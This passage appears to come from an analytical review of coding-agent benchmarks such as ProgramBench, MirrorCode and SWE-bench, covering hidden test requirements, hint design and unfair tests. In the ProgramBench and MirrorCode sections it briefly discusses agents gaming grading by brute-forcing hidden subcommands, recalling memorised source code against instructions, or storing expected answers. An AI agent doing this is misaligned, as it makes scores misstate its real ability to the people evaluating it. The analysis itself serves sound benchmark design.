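Yang and colleagues ran nine models, and none passed every test on any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 52% of the tests on an average task, slightly more than Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.4 passed 38%.

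About a week after the release, GPT-5.5 became the first model to solve a task. Yang described the result in *Benchtalks #2* (2026), an interview by Snorkel AI, a company that builds datasets and benchmarks. The program was cmatrix, a terminal animation and one of the easiest in the set. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 still solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. These results predate Claude Opus 5 and other later models, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

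### The case for testing anything the program does

Yang and colleagues regard any deterministic, observable behaviour of the original program as fair to test. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The agent can run the original program with any input, so the program is a complete specification.
2. Every test runs the program and checks something observable, such as its output or the files it creates. No test depends on the names or structure of the original code.
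3. The agent can therefore learn what any test demands by running the same command.
4. Sorting meaningful behaviour from accidents of implementation is subjective and takes too much work for 200 programs, so the benchmark doesn't attempt it.
5. Well-maintained programs document their commands, so an agent that explores sensibly will know where to look.

In Yao and colleagues' notation for TestJack, this makes B(P), the behaviour that the task requires, equal to B(G), everything that the reference program does consistently. A test then can't be too strict in their sense, because none of the reference program's consistent behaviour counts as incidental. This is an advantage over SWE-bench, because no agent will fail for choosing a different function name or have to guess the wording of a warning, which it can trigger and copy.

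The weak point is the step from "the agent can run the program" to "the agent can learn what the tests demand". Chen and colleagues write each ProgramBench test as a triple (a, s, B(a, s)). Here a is the text typed after the program's name, s is any further input, and B(a, s) is the original program's output. If B̂ is the agent's program and N is the number of tests, its test pass rate is

TestRate = (1/N) × (number of tests for which B̂(a, s) = B(a, s))

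The agent can find out B(a, s) for any a and s, but it doesn't know which pairs the tests use. Running the same command as a test gives the answer, as Yang and colleagues say, but only if the agent has thought of that command. This is a small obstacle if a documented flag suggests the command, but otherwise the agent has to search for it.

Yang and colleagues accept part of this. They agree that it would be wrong to penalise an agent for missing a function that neither the documentation, the help text nor typical exploration reveals. But if an agent never tries an unusual combination of documented flags, they count that as a fair failure, because they want to measure how thoroughly it explores. The benchmark's fairness therefore depends mostly on whether its programs document their commands. To check this, Yang and colleagues reviewed all 200 tasks and found no test that used a flag or subcommand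 missing from the documentation.

Their point about subjectivity is stronger for small details of output than for whole commands. Their example is the eighth decimal place of a calculation, which matters for a satellite's trajectory and for little else. They found only five tasks where such details might plausibly appear, including a calculator and a molecular simulator, and on inspection found no tests that depended on them. But some cases are clear even if the boundary is blurred, and a subcommand that appears nowhere in the documentation is surely one. The better reason for not sorting behaviours by hand is the amount of work, since the 200 tasks have 248,853 tests.

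### Two hidden commands in seqtk

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* claims to have found such a case in the task based on seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequence data. According to the post, the tests use two subcommands, `hrum` (the post's spelling) and `kfreq`, that the material given to the agent being tested never mentions. The post also claims that the agent that wrote the tests knew these subcommands were undocumented.

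This contradicts the audit. If the post is right, the reviewers missed at least one task, and anyone can check by comparing the seqtk tests with the documentation and help text that the agent receives. The mistake is plausible because ProgramBench's test-writing agent reads the source code and tries to reach every line, and the code for an undocumented command looks like any other untested code.

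The consequences for the seqtk task are serious. A single test of a command that the agent doesn't know about is enough to make it fail the whole task. ProgramBench also lists seqtk among its 28 easy tasks, the ones that agents should solve first. The difficulty score comes from the program's size and the number of other packages it needs:

difficulty = log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + number of packages) − 2

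Scores below 2 count as easy. The formula tracks performance, since Opus 4.7 passed 73.8% of the tests on easy tasks and 25.0% on hard ones. But it doesn't measure how hard a program's behaviour is to discover, so a small program with a secret command still counts as easy.

The seqtk example is one task out of 200, so it can't explain why nine models failed all the others. The post's title is much broader than its evidence, and GPT-5.5's success with cmatrix shows that at least one task is possible. The seqtk example does undermine confidence in the audit, because nobody knows how many similar cases the audit missed.

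Yang answered the general complaint in the Snorkel AI interview, recalling that people had also called SWE-bench impossible when it came out. He described ProgramBench as a test of curiosity and said that an agent that hasn't probed the program enough will fail, however good it is at engineering. SWE-bench is a mixed precedent, though, because agents went on to solve most of it but some of its tests proved unfair.

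### What it costs to guess a name

An agent could find a hidden subcommand by trying every possible name. Most programs print the same error message for any subcommand they don't recognise, so a different response would reveal a real one. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 four-letter lowercase names, such as `hrum`, and 26⁵ = 11,881,376 five-letter ones, such as `kfreq`. If the agent can run the program 100 times a second on one processor, it might manage 2,000 runs a second on the 20 that ProgramBench provides.

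| Length of name | Names to try | At 100 runs a second | At 2,000 runs a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four letters | 456,976 | 76 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Five letters | 11,881,376 | 33 hours | 99 minutes |
| Six letters | 308,915,776 | 36 days | 43 hours |

The four-letter search fits within the six-hour limit at either speed, and the five-letter search fits if the agent uses all the processors. A single action can last only three minutes, but the agent can leave the search running in the background. So even if the post is right about seqtk, the task isn't strictly impossible. If the hidden name had six letters, a full search would take too long at either speed.

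None of this shows much about engineering skill. The search is a short loop that the agent would have to run on every program without knowing whether there was anything to find, and usually it would find nothing. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that tests of unadvertised functions could encourage agents to probe programs with random inputs instead of forming hypotheses.

An agent might also remember the names, since seqtk is open source and its code may well be in a model's training data. ProgramBench instructs agents to work only from observation even if they recognise the program, but its grading can't distinguish an agent that guessed `kfreq` from one that recalled it. A test of a hidden command therefore mostly rewards memory or brute force.

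*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* proposes that benchmarks should mostly test behaviour that an agent can "reasonably find", and acknowledges that people will disagree about what that means. A designer could still turn it into a workable rule. One version would allow a test only if every subcommand and flag it uses appears in the documentation, the help text or an error message that the agent is likely to trigger. A script could apply most of that rule. Another version would have several agents explore the program without its source code, within a fixed budget, and drop any test of a command that none of them found. Like TestJack's rule, this version would use current models as the standard.

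The post also suggests giving important behaviour more weight than rarely used features, and checking whether other software that depends on the program still works with the agent's version. The second idea avoids the argument about hidden commands, because leaving out `kfreq` does no harm if no other software uses it. But this check would only work for programs that other software relies on, which rules out most games and terminal animations.

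### When the agent had the information

Many failures on ProgramBench are unrelated to secret commands. Chen and colleagues describe one such case involving gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates and has a large library of built-in functions in named groups. An agent running GPT-5.5 obtained the full list of groups on its fourth turn. It never mentioned six of them again and left them out of its program, so it failed 126 tests. Those tests are fair by any reasonable standard of discoverability, because the agent had already found what it needed.

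To see how much of the problem was poor exploration, Chen and colleagues built SpecFirst, which splits the work between two agents. The first only runs the original program and writes down how it behaves, including with empty inputs, conflicting flags and malformed files. The second writes the new program from that description, though it can still run the original. Across all 200 tasks, with four models, SpecFirst raised test pass rates by 6.9% to 21.3% compared with a single agent that explored and coded as it went.

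So agents were missing behaviour that they could have found, which supports Yang's point about curiosity. But the gains are modest, and the experiment doesn't show what share of the remaining failures are fair. To find out, someone would have to sort the failed tests by whether the agent had any clue that the behaviour existed.

### MirrorCode

MirrorCode comes from Epoch AI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its tasks are like ProgramBench's in most respects. The agent has documentation and an executable that it can run but not read, it works offline, and it must pass every test. It also sees example tests and can use a tool that scores its code on them while it works. According to Epoch AI, each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and the designers hold back an average of 34%. The held-back tests are there to catch an agent that merely stores the expected answers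 in a table.

MirrorCode's designers selected its 25 programs by hand, from small Unix utilities to interpreters for programming languages. An early version had four programs, which they chose because a human engineer could plausibly rebuild them under similar constraints. Yang and colleagues cite this as the alternative to their own approach. One of MirrorCode's developers has said that doing the same checks for 200 programs would have taken huge resources.

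MirrorCode's budgets are also much larger. The benchmark's main page, Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, describes a run that lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The original experiments gave agents a billion tokens on most tasks, with no time limit. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. It also leaves out the small programs, so its scores aren't comparable with the original ones.

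Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led on MirrorCode at release with 56%. Every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task*. One of Opus 4.7's most impressive results was rebuilding gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. This took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that the same work would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks, but Tom Adamczewski, who led MirrorCode's engineering, said on Epoch AI's podcast that such estimates are guesses.

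Under the benchmark's own rule, even gotree remains unsolved. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on an unusual case in a command for editing dates. Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect, which seems right.

### Why the scores might differ

The gap between 0% and 56% doesn't come from the choice of model, because Opus 4.7 attempted both benchmarks, or from the pass rule, because both require every test. Size doesn't explain it either. At release, no model could solve even the smallest ProgramBench programs, while agents came within one test of rebuilding a 16,000-line program in MirrorCode. That leaves a good many differences:

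| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs | 200, with mostly automatic selection | 25, vetted by hand |
| Tests the agent can see | None | About two-thirds |
| Feedback during the work | Only the agent's own comparisons with the original | A tool that scores its code on the visible tests |
| Source of the tests | An agent that reads the source code and aims for full coverage, plus some of the developers' tests | The developers' tests, real-world data and tests written with a language model's help |
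| What a test compares | Output, exit codes or files, depending on the test | The exact output |
| Limits on a run | 1,000 steps and six hours | A billion tokens on most tasks originally; 10 billion tokens and seven days on the leaderboard |
| Reasoning effort | The vendor's default | High where possible, on the leaderboard |
| Scaffold | Shell commands only | Shell commands, a file editor and automatic shortening of long histories |
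| Programming language | The agent's choice | Set by the task |

Two of these differences ought to make ProgramBench easier. Its agents can choose the programming language that suits them best, and some of its tests check only that the output contains a particular piece of text.

Yang and colleagues conclude that ProgramBench's limits on time and steps didn't hold the agents back. In 98.1% of runs, the agent submitted its work before reaching either limit, and GPT-5.4 made only 16 calls to the model on an average task. The limits probably had little direct effect, but an agent that can't see any tests has little way of knowing how much it has missed. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski says that agents can keep working on MirrorCode for a very long time, partly because the task is specified precisely enough for them to know how far they have got. A larger budget may therefore help only an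 agent that has some reason to keep going.

The visible tests could also solve the problem of hidden commands. Suppose the designers hold back 34% of the tests at random. If only one test uses an undocumented command, the agent has a 34% chance of never seeing an example of it. If three tests use the command, the chance falls to about 4% (0.34³), and with five it is below 0.5%. So if seqtk were a MirrorCode task with a handful of tests for `kfreq`, the agent would almost certainly learn that the command existed. The agent would still have to work out exactly what the command does, which is a more reasonable thing to test.

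Memorisation is another possible factor, since both benchmarks use open-source programs. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to dominate the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped. On ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues made agents use a different language from the original, which should make remembered code harder to reproduce. The two Claude Opus models did worse, but all three GPT models did better. Neither benchmark's results show whether memorisation helped more on one than on the other.

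No experiment has separated these explanations. The visible tests and the vetting seem the most likely causes, but this is a guess based on how the benchmarks work. Someone could check the effect of visible tests fairly easily by running the same agent with and without them, either hiding the example tests in MirrorCode or revealing two-thirds of the tests in ProgramBench. Until someone does, the scores of 0% on ProgramBench and 56% on MirrorCode aren't good evidence either that agents can't rebuild programs or that ProgramBench is unfair.

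### Copying a program's bugs

Vetting and example tests don't remove every oddity from these tasks. An engineer tried to rebuild some of the MirrorCode programs by hand, as a human comparison, and found it very hard to match them exactly. Most programs have bugs, and a faithful copy has to include them. The engineer had to understand what the program was meant to do, work out what was causing it to do something else, and reproduce the mistake. With some of the less polished programs, the engineer had to wreck a clean design to produce the same wrong values. Small differences in how computers handle decimals or regional settings also caused trouble.

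The engineer used a tool that generates many test inputs to look for unusual cases. It helped a lot, but the engineer doesn't recall ever getting a perfect final score. According to the same account, much of the work on MirrorCode went into filtering out unfair programs, but those that remained were still full of quirks.

Whether a test should require an agent to reproduce a bug depends on what the copy is for. If other software relies on the original, as it might in a bank, the copy may need to keep the bug, because fixing it could break programs that work around it. But if the aim is to find out whether an agent can build good software, requiring the bug penalises an agent for sensibly leaving it out. Both benchmarks compare the agent's program with the original and so treat bugs as requirements. Their scores measure how well agents can make exact replacements, which is a narrower skill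 than building software from scratch.

### Writing the behaviour down instead

Three of ProgramBench's researchers, including Yang, later worked on *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which has nearly the opposite rule. *E2E-SWE* also asks agents to build whole programs without internet access, but it gives them a written specification instead of an original program to run. The specifications have a median length of about 17,000 characters. Every behaviour that the tests check must appear in the specification or follow from a standard convention in the field. If a test depends on a choice that the specification leaves open, the designers either add the choice to the specification or loosen the test.

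Claude Opus 5 did best on E2E-SWE, solving 67.7% of the 186 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 is more useful for comparing the two benchmarks, because it solved 22.6% of the tasks on E2E-SWE and none on ProgramBench, although the median original program is about the same size on both. Discovery may not explain all of that difference, since the median E2E-SWE task has 38 tests and the median ProgramBench task has 770, which gives an agent far fewer chances to fail a test on E2E-SWE.

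Ding and colleagues chose this rule so that a low score would reflect the agent and not the task. They assume a person has already worked out the requirements with a language model's help, and measure how well an agent carries them out, but they don't claim that the specification stage is unimportant. An agent could do very well on E2E-SWE and still be hopeless at working out how an old, badly documented program behaves, which is a common job in real software teams.

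A designer who wants to measure both abilities could follow ICAE-Bench and give agents the same programs and tests under two conditions, one with only the executable and its documentation and one that adds a full written specification. The difference between the scores would show how much the agent loses by having to discover the behaviour itself. The comparison would also expose tests like those for `kfreq`, which agents would pass easily with the specification and almost never without it.

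## Writing the task description: what to state and what to leave out

The SWE-bench Verified task pylint-4551 is based on an issue with pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. Pyreverse comes with Pylint, which checks Python code for mistakes. Pyreverse ignored type hints such as `a: str`, which marks the parameter `a` as text. A user reported this with a short example and a picture of the current diagram, and asked for the diagram to show "something like" `a : String` instead.

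The developer who fixed the pyreverse issue put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. The issue doesn't mention the function. An agent could make pyreverse draw the right diagram and still fail, because a test file that can't import a name stops with an error before any of its tests run. According to OpenAI, many valid solutions fail this way.

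### Issue reports as specifications

The issue was fine for its original purpose. A maintainer who reads "something like" can settle the exact text, name any new functions, write tests to match, and ask the user if something is unclear. A benchmark keeps the issue and the final tests but omits what happened in between, so the agent has to match decisions that nobody had made when the user wrote the issue.

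Bigger tasks don't come with longer issues. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether models can fix issues and prove the fixes correct, compared Verified with the Python tasks it took from SWE-bench Pro. The median issue text is about the same length (1,185 characters in Verified and 1,226 in Pro), but the average Pro solution changes ten times as many lines. The model doesn't necessarily have ten times as much to guess, because much of a typical Pro solution repeats one change in behaviour across many places in the code. *SWE-Proof* needed slightly fewer functions per task to specify the behaviour the tests check in Pro than in Verified.

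Some issues have the opposite problem and give the solution away. *Revisiting SWE-Bench* found that leaked solutions had influenced about a third of the successes of the best agent on the leaderboard at the time, which ran on GPT-4. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found several issues in Verified that describe the reference solution word for word, down to the files to change. Users who have already worked out a fix naturally include it in the issue, but then the agent only has to copy it into the code.

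### How common hidden names are

Jatin Ganhotra, in *Hidden naming contracts in SWE-agent benchmarks* (2026), describes tests that require a name that appears in the reference solution but not in the issue or the repository. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork*, which cites Ganhotra, counts tasks where the new code defines a name that the new tests use, or the other way round. It finds 68 among the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, so about a quarter could have this problem.

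The share is higher among tasks that add new names and mention at least one of them in both code and tests. It is 66 of 131 in SWE-bench Pro, 44 of 142 in FEA-Bench, and 29 of 40 in a set of Java tasks from Multi-SWE-bench. All these counts are upper limits on the number of tasks with hidden names. The search compares code with tests and ignores the issue, so some of the names may be in the issue or follow an obvious pattern in the repository.

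A designer can discard underspecified tasks or add the missing information. Scale AI chose to add information for SWE-bench Pro. Its research arm, Scale Labs, says experts refined underspecified issues so that agents could solve them, while keeping the technical challenge. OpenAI still considers about 30% of Pro's tasks broken, in part because of underspecified descriptions. The additions may also have made some tasks too easy.

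### Which names to give, and how much to say about them

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* calls such additions "hints" and separates two decisions that designers usually make together. Selection means choosing which functions, classes, files and other program elements to mention, and projection means choosing how much to reveal about each. A hint that lists 20 functions reveals the structure of a solution even if it describes none of them. Naming only one function can still reveal the hard part if the hint explains its algorithm.

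For selection, the researchers propose a rule called DefUse:

1. Compare the code before and after the reference solution, and list the names that are new. Do the same for the tests.
2. Keep each name that the new code defines and the new tests use.
3. Also keep each name that the new tests define and the new code uses, as when a test builds an input that the solution has to read.

If Δc is the change to the code and Δt the change to the tests, the rule selects

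(def(Δc) ∩ use(Δt)) ∪ (def(Δt) ∩ use(Δc))

In the pylint task, the new code defines `get_annotation` and the tests import it, so DefUse selects it. DefUse would leave out a helper function that only the new code calls. Other benchmarks select more names. Doc2Feat-bench selects any new name that appears in both the code and the tests, including ordinary imports and field accesses, and FEA-Bench selects everything the solution newly defines.

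The paper argues that DefUse's selection of names is both necessary and sufficient. It is necessary because the developer chose these names freely but the tests require them, so an agent that does the work perfectly can still fail by choosing a different name. It is sufficient because the tests don't use any other new names, so the agent can rename, move or drop the elements they refer to without affecting the result.

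For projection, the researchers propose a format called Declaration, which includes only what a colleague could read from the line that declares the element. It gives the element's name, its kind (function, class, variable or file), the file it belongs in, whether that file is new and, for a function, its signature (the arguments it takes).

The example comes from Ansible, a tool for managing many computers at once. The task is to add a function that chooses a locale, the setting that controls the language and character encoding of a program's output. The Declaration hint gives the function's signature, `get_best_parsable_locale(module, preferences=None)`, and the new file it belongs in, `lib/ansible/module_utils/common/locale.py`. A full hint in the style of SWE-bench Pro is 13 times as long and also gives the command to run, the locales to prefer and the exception to raise.

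### Requirements that aren't names

The necessity argument is slightly too strong because DefUse never checks whether the issue already contains the name, but this only makes some hints redundant. The sufficiency argument has a bigger gap, because a test can also reject correct work when its values, messages or ordering differ from those the test requires.

The Ansible function illustrates this. In a later release than the one the benchmark uses, the Ansible Project's *test_locale.py* has five short tests. In one, the available locales are `C.utf8`, `en_US.utf8`, `C` and `POSIX`, the caller states no preference, and the function must return `C.utf8`. An agent could reasonably put `en_US.utf8` first, since the aim is to get output in English, but it would fail this test. The Declaration hint shows that callers can pass a list of preferences, but not what the function should do without one.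 If the original tests were similar, an agent would need to learn the order from the issue or guess it.

The tests also replace `module.run_command`, Ansible's function for running other programs, with a stand-in that returns a made-up list of locales. A solution that ran the program through Python's standard library instead would get the real list from the test computer and probably fail. Requiring `module.run_command` is easier to defend, because an agent can see how other Ansible code runs programs.

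The hint could omit even some names. In django-14725, which OpenAI describes in the same audit as the pylint task, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. Declaration doesn't list parameters among the kinds of element, so whether the hint would include `edit_only` depends on how the software that extracts the names handles new parameters.

So DefUse is enough to prevent failures over the names it covers. That is useful, but it falls short of the researchers' claim that DefUse discloses "the full interface contract and nothing else". *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, shows how much more a description may need. One of its tasks is to let users merge summaries in FlexiChains, a Julia package. The original description had 68 words and covered the main use. The benchmark's designers added to that text,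 bringing it to 401 words, and left the tests unchanged.

Most of the new text describes behaviour that the tests check: which value is kept when two summaries overlap, what happens to missing combinations, when a warning should appear, and how to merge three or more summaries. An agent might have inferred some of this, since Julia's own `merge` function for dictionaries keeps the last value. Making the description six times as long is hard to justify if a careful engineer would have worked out half of it anyway.

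### What happened when researchers varied the hints

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* tested hints on Python tasks from Doc2Feat-bench, FEA-Bench, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-rebench, and on Java tasks from Multi-SWE-bench. Three models worked on the Python tasks through the same simple scaffold, with up to 250 steps per attempt. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash did the Java tasks. To limit costs, each model attempted each of its tasks once per condition.

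In the first comparison, every hint used the Declaration format and only the selection changed. These are the results on 131 tasks from SWE-bench Pro:

| Selection | Elements named per task | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 | GPT 5.6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hint | 0 | 11 (8.4%) | 8 (6.1%) | 77 (58.8%) |
| DefUse | 1.2 | 17 (13.0%) | 20 (15.3%) | 91 (69.5%) |
| Doc2Feat-bench rule | 4.8 | 26 (19.8%) | 21 (16.0%) | 92 (70.2%) |
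| FEA-Bench rule | 7.7 | 27 (20.6%) | 27 (20.6%) | 94 (71.8%) |
| Pro-style rule | 17.2 | 29 (22.1%) | 29 (22.1%) | 95 (72.5%) |

People wrote SWE-bench Pro's real hints by hand. The last row imitates them with an automatic rule that names everything that differs between the old and new code, so the figure of 17.2 doesn't measure how many elements the real hints name.

For Luna, the strongest of the three, DefUse did almost as well as selections that named 4 to 14 times as many elements. The other two gained more from the longer lists, perhaps because they needed help designing the solution, which a benchmark shouldn't give.

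These differences look less reliable given the noise in the study's results. The researchers ran the no-hint condition twice because they repeated the comparison with hints that gave only names. Luna solved 77 tasks in one run and 85 in the other. That difference of eight is twice the gap between DefUse and the Pro-style rule, and more than half of the apparent gain from using DefUse.

Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. DeepSeek solved 3 of 40 Java tasks without hints, 13 with DefUse and 12 to 15 with the other rules. This is good evidence for the shorter hints. On 40 FEA-Bench tasks, Luna solved 31 without hints and 27 to 32 with them. On SWE-rebench, DeepSeek solved 11 of 26 tasks without hints and fewer with every kind of hint, in the worst case only 2. On Doc2Feat-bench, DeepSeek and MiniMax solved at most 2 of 31 tasks whatever the hint.

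The second comparison kept the DefUse selection and varied how much each hint revealed. It used the 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks where DefUse selects at least one name. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the reference solution before writing the descriptions of what each element does.

| Information about each element | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 | GPT 5.6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hint | 7 | 2 | 38 |
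| Name only | 15 | 7 | 37 |
| Declaration | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Declaration and a one-sentence description | 11 | 11 | 45 |
| Pro-style: also a paragraph on behaviour | 19 | 16 | 39 |

Declaration helped all three models, so it probably has a real effect on these tasks. Luna solved 11 fewer tasks when the hint contained everything in Declaration and more, which is harder to explain. The longer text may have distracted the model, or much of the difference may be due to chance.

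A further experiment with DeepSeek on the same 68 tasks makes the numbers even harder to trust. DeepSeek solved 42.6% of the tasks when given names and both kinds of description, and 72.1%, or 49 tasks, when also given the rest of Declaration. But this fuller hint has nominally the same content as the Pro-style hint in the table, with which DeepSeek solved only 19 tasks. The researchers say that the two versions present the information differently and warn against comparing them. If presentation accounts for the difference of 30 tasks, it has a larger effect than almost anything else they tested.

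### Did the hint remove guesswork or give away the answer?

Even a reliable increase in the solve rate doesn't show whether a hint was fair. In the earlier score formula, S = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a, a hint can raise S in two ways. It can reduce r, the rate of false rejections, by telling the agent which name to use, or it can increase c, the true share of correct solutions, by telling the agent how to do the work.

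Suppose 60% of an agent's solutions are correct (c = 0.60), and the tests reject a quarter of those (r = 0.25) and accept no wrong ones. The score is 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. A hint that only fixes the naming problem brings r to zero and the score to 0.60. A hint that only gives away solutions might raise c to 0.80, which also gives a score of 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Readers can't tell from the score whether a hint made the benchmark more accurate or easier.

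A designer can learn more from the solutions that failed without the hint. In the pylint task, the designer could rename the agent's function in a failed patch to `get_annotation` and run the tests again. If the patch now passes, the agent lacked only the name. Some agents will have organised the code without a matching function, and a person would have to judge those patches.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* instead used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to rate 787 pieces of hint text from the 68 tasks. Luna scored each piece from 0 to 3 on necessity, disclosure and guidance. Necessity measures how hard the information would be to recover without the reference solution, from 0 if the issue states it to 3 if the developer chose it freely. Disclosure measures how much of the solution the piece contains, and guidance measures how far it directs the agent's actions.

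| Information | Necessity | Disclosure | Guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature | 2.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Name | 1.88 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| File path | 1.19 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Short description | 1.19 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Paragraph on behaviour | 1.82 | 1.81 | 1.68 |

Declaration was almost certain to score zero for disclosure, because the judge's instructions define a name, a location or a way of calling something as zero disclosure. The zeros are therefore weak evidence that Declaration reveals nothing, since a signature can reveal a design decision. For example, the signature in the Ansible hint shows that callers should be able to supply their own list of preferred locales, which the agent might not have thought of.

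Paragraphs on behaviour score almost as high on necessity as names do, so they often contain something that the agent needs and can't find. They also disclose the most. Deleting them all would remove legitimate requirements along with the spoilers, as the Ansible example suggests, so it would be better to edit them line by line. The judge is a rough guide to which lines should go, because its three ratings of the same description agreed completely only about 41% of the time.

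### Letting the agent ask

Another option is to leave the description vague and let the agent ask about what is missing. Ambig-SWE, by Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents notice that a task is underspecified and get the missing information. LHAW, by Pu and colleagues (2026), systematically removes information from long tasks and runs agents on the altered tasks to measure the effect.

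ICAE-Bench gives the agent a vague request and a simulated user it can question. This setup is closer to ordinary work than a long specification is, and a low score can show that an agent proceeds when it should ask for clarification. But the score also depends on the simulated user, which may answer the same question differently between runs or reveal part of the solution without being asked.

Letting the agent ask questions also doesn't help much with hidden names. No sensible agent would ask the pyreverse user what to call an internal function, and the user wouldn't care. The designer has to supply such names or change the tests so that the names don't matter. Questions work better for choices the user would have an opinion about, such as which locale to prefer.

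GitHub issues may be the wrong starting point for coding agent benchmarks. *Saving SWE Bench* (2026) argues that these issues don't reflect how developers talk to coding assistants, and that scores based on them overestimate how well agents perform in practice.

### Which parts of a bug report matter

In *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?*, Khatib, Mathews and colleagues (2026) changed SWE-bench Pro task descriptions in 17 ways to see what two models, Qwen and Gemma, do when information is missing and they can't ask for it. Qwen searched more widely and sometimes ran out of turns. Gemma quickly settled on a plausible interpretation and wrote a patch for it.

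A blog post about the study, also called *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?* (2026), gives figures for four of the changes. The experiment covered 283 bug-fixing tasks, with three runs for each version, and the figures are drops in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points:

| Change to the description | Qwen | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the list of requirements | 64.6 | 55.4 |
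| Remove references to files | 39.5 | 28.6 |
| Remove section headings | 30.4 | 9.6 |
| Flatten lists into plain text | 26.6 | 10.8 |

The post reports a 100% solve rate with the full description, apparently because the comparison starts from tasks that each model had already solved at least once. If so, part of every drop is probably due to chance, since a model that solves a task once won't always solve it again. Chance could explain much of Gemma's smaller drops, but it is unlikely to explain the drop from removing the requirements, which Pro's writers wrote with reference to the tests. Still, this experiment can't show how much of the requirements list is necessary information and how much is spoilers, for the same reason that solve rates couldn't show this for hints.

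The last two rows matter when comparing descriptions because those changes removed no substantive information. A designer who adds a missing fact to a description should keep the layout the same, because otherwise a change in the score may come from the layout rather than the fact.

Khatib and colleagues also analyzed the results of 87 agents on 433 issues from SWE-bench Verified. According to the blog post, the odds of success were 3.6 times as high when the report suggested a fix, 2.5 times as high when it included a script to reproduce the bug, and 2.3 times as high when it named the files to change. Longer reports had lower odds of success. These are only associations, and longer reports may describe harder bugs.

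A team that wants its own agent to fix bugs should include any suggested fixes and file names in the task description. A benchmark designer has to be more careful, because these details reveal part of the solution. *SWE-sweep* (2026), in which agents have to find bugs as well as fix them, first told agents which files the correct fixes changed, then gave them the line numbers too. Adding the line numbers doubled the solve rate, to 19.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 10.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

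If the tests import a new function from a particular file, the task description needs to give the agent that file's path. The location of a fault in existing code is usually a spoiler, because finding the fault is part of the task.

Much of this evidence is about bugs rather than features. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) classified 441 of the 500 issues in Verified as bug reports and only 41 as feature requests. Designers of feature benchmarks therefore have less evidence to work from, even though hidden names are most likely to cause trouble with new features.

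### Writing a description for the Ansible task

The following procedure combines DefUse and Declaration with a separate check for behaviour. It uses the later version of the Ansible tests and assumes the designer starts with only a vague request for a function that picks a suitable locale.

1. Say what the user needs and why. Ansible reads the output of other programs, so it needs that output in a predictable form.
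2. Go through the tests and list everything they demand, including values and orders as well as names.
3. For each demand, ask whether the agent could infer it or find it in the repository. State the ones it couldn't, in terms of what a caller would see.
4. Remove anything that only explains how the reference solution works.
5. Show the result to people or agents who haven't seen the solution, and find out what they still have to guess.

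For this task, steps 2 and 3 might produce the following list:

| What the tests demand | Could the agent know it? | State it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The function's name and file | No, neither exists yet | Yes |
| An optional list of preferences, with the best first | No, this is a design choice | Yes |
| `C.utf8` before `en_US.utf8` by default | No, the reverse is also sensible | Yes |
| `C` if nothing on the list is available | Probably, since every system has it | Yes, because it takes only a few words |
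| Running other programs through `module` | Yes, from other Ansible code | No |

The resulting description could read:

> Ansible reads the output of other programs and needs it in English, in a form it can parse. Add `get_best_parsable_locale(module, preferences=None)` in a new file, `lib/ansible/module_utils/common/locale.py`. It should return the first locale in `preferences` that is available on the computer, or `C` if none is available. By default, it should prefer `C.utf8`, then `en_US.utf8`.

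This leaves out the command that lists the locales and how the function handles errors, which these tests don't check. It also leaves out that the Ansible Project's *locale.py* looks for both `C.utf8` and `C.UTF-8`, because systems spell the names differently. A careful engineer might think of that unprompted, though these tests don't check for it.

For step 5, the designer could run several agents with and without the sentence about the default order. If an agent returns `en_US.utf8` when `C.utf8` is also available, but passes every other test, it was missing only that sentence. An agent that returns a French locale has misunderstood the task, and adding the order to the description would only hide that.

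## Tests that reject correct solutions

A developer who writes a test for a bug fix usually has the fix already. The easiest method is to run the fixed code and require exactly what it returns. This suits the project, because an exact test catches any later change in behaviour, and nobody is going to fix the same bug again in a different way. The incidental details in the test only become a problem when a benchmark designer uses it to grade other solutions, which can be correct without matching those details.

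### Four correct solutions that fail

In the Verified task sympy-18199, the function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for a number x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses x = 0 when p divides a. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should find 0, because 17 divides both 0⁵ and 17². A correct fix can be a couple of lines that check whether p divides a and, if so, include 0 in the answer.

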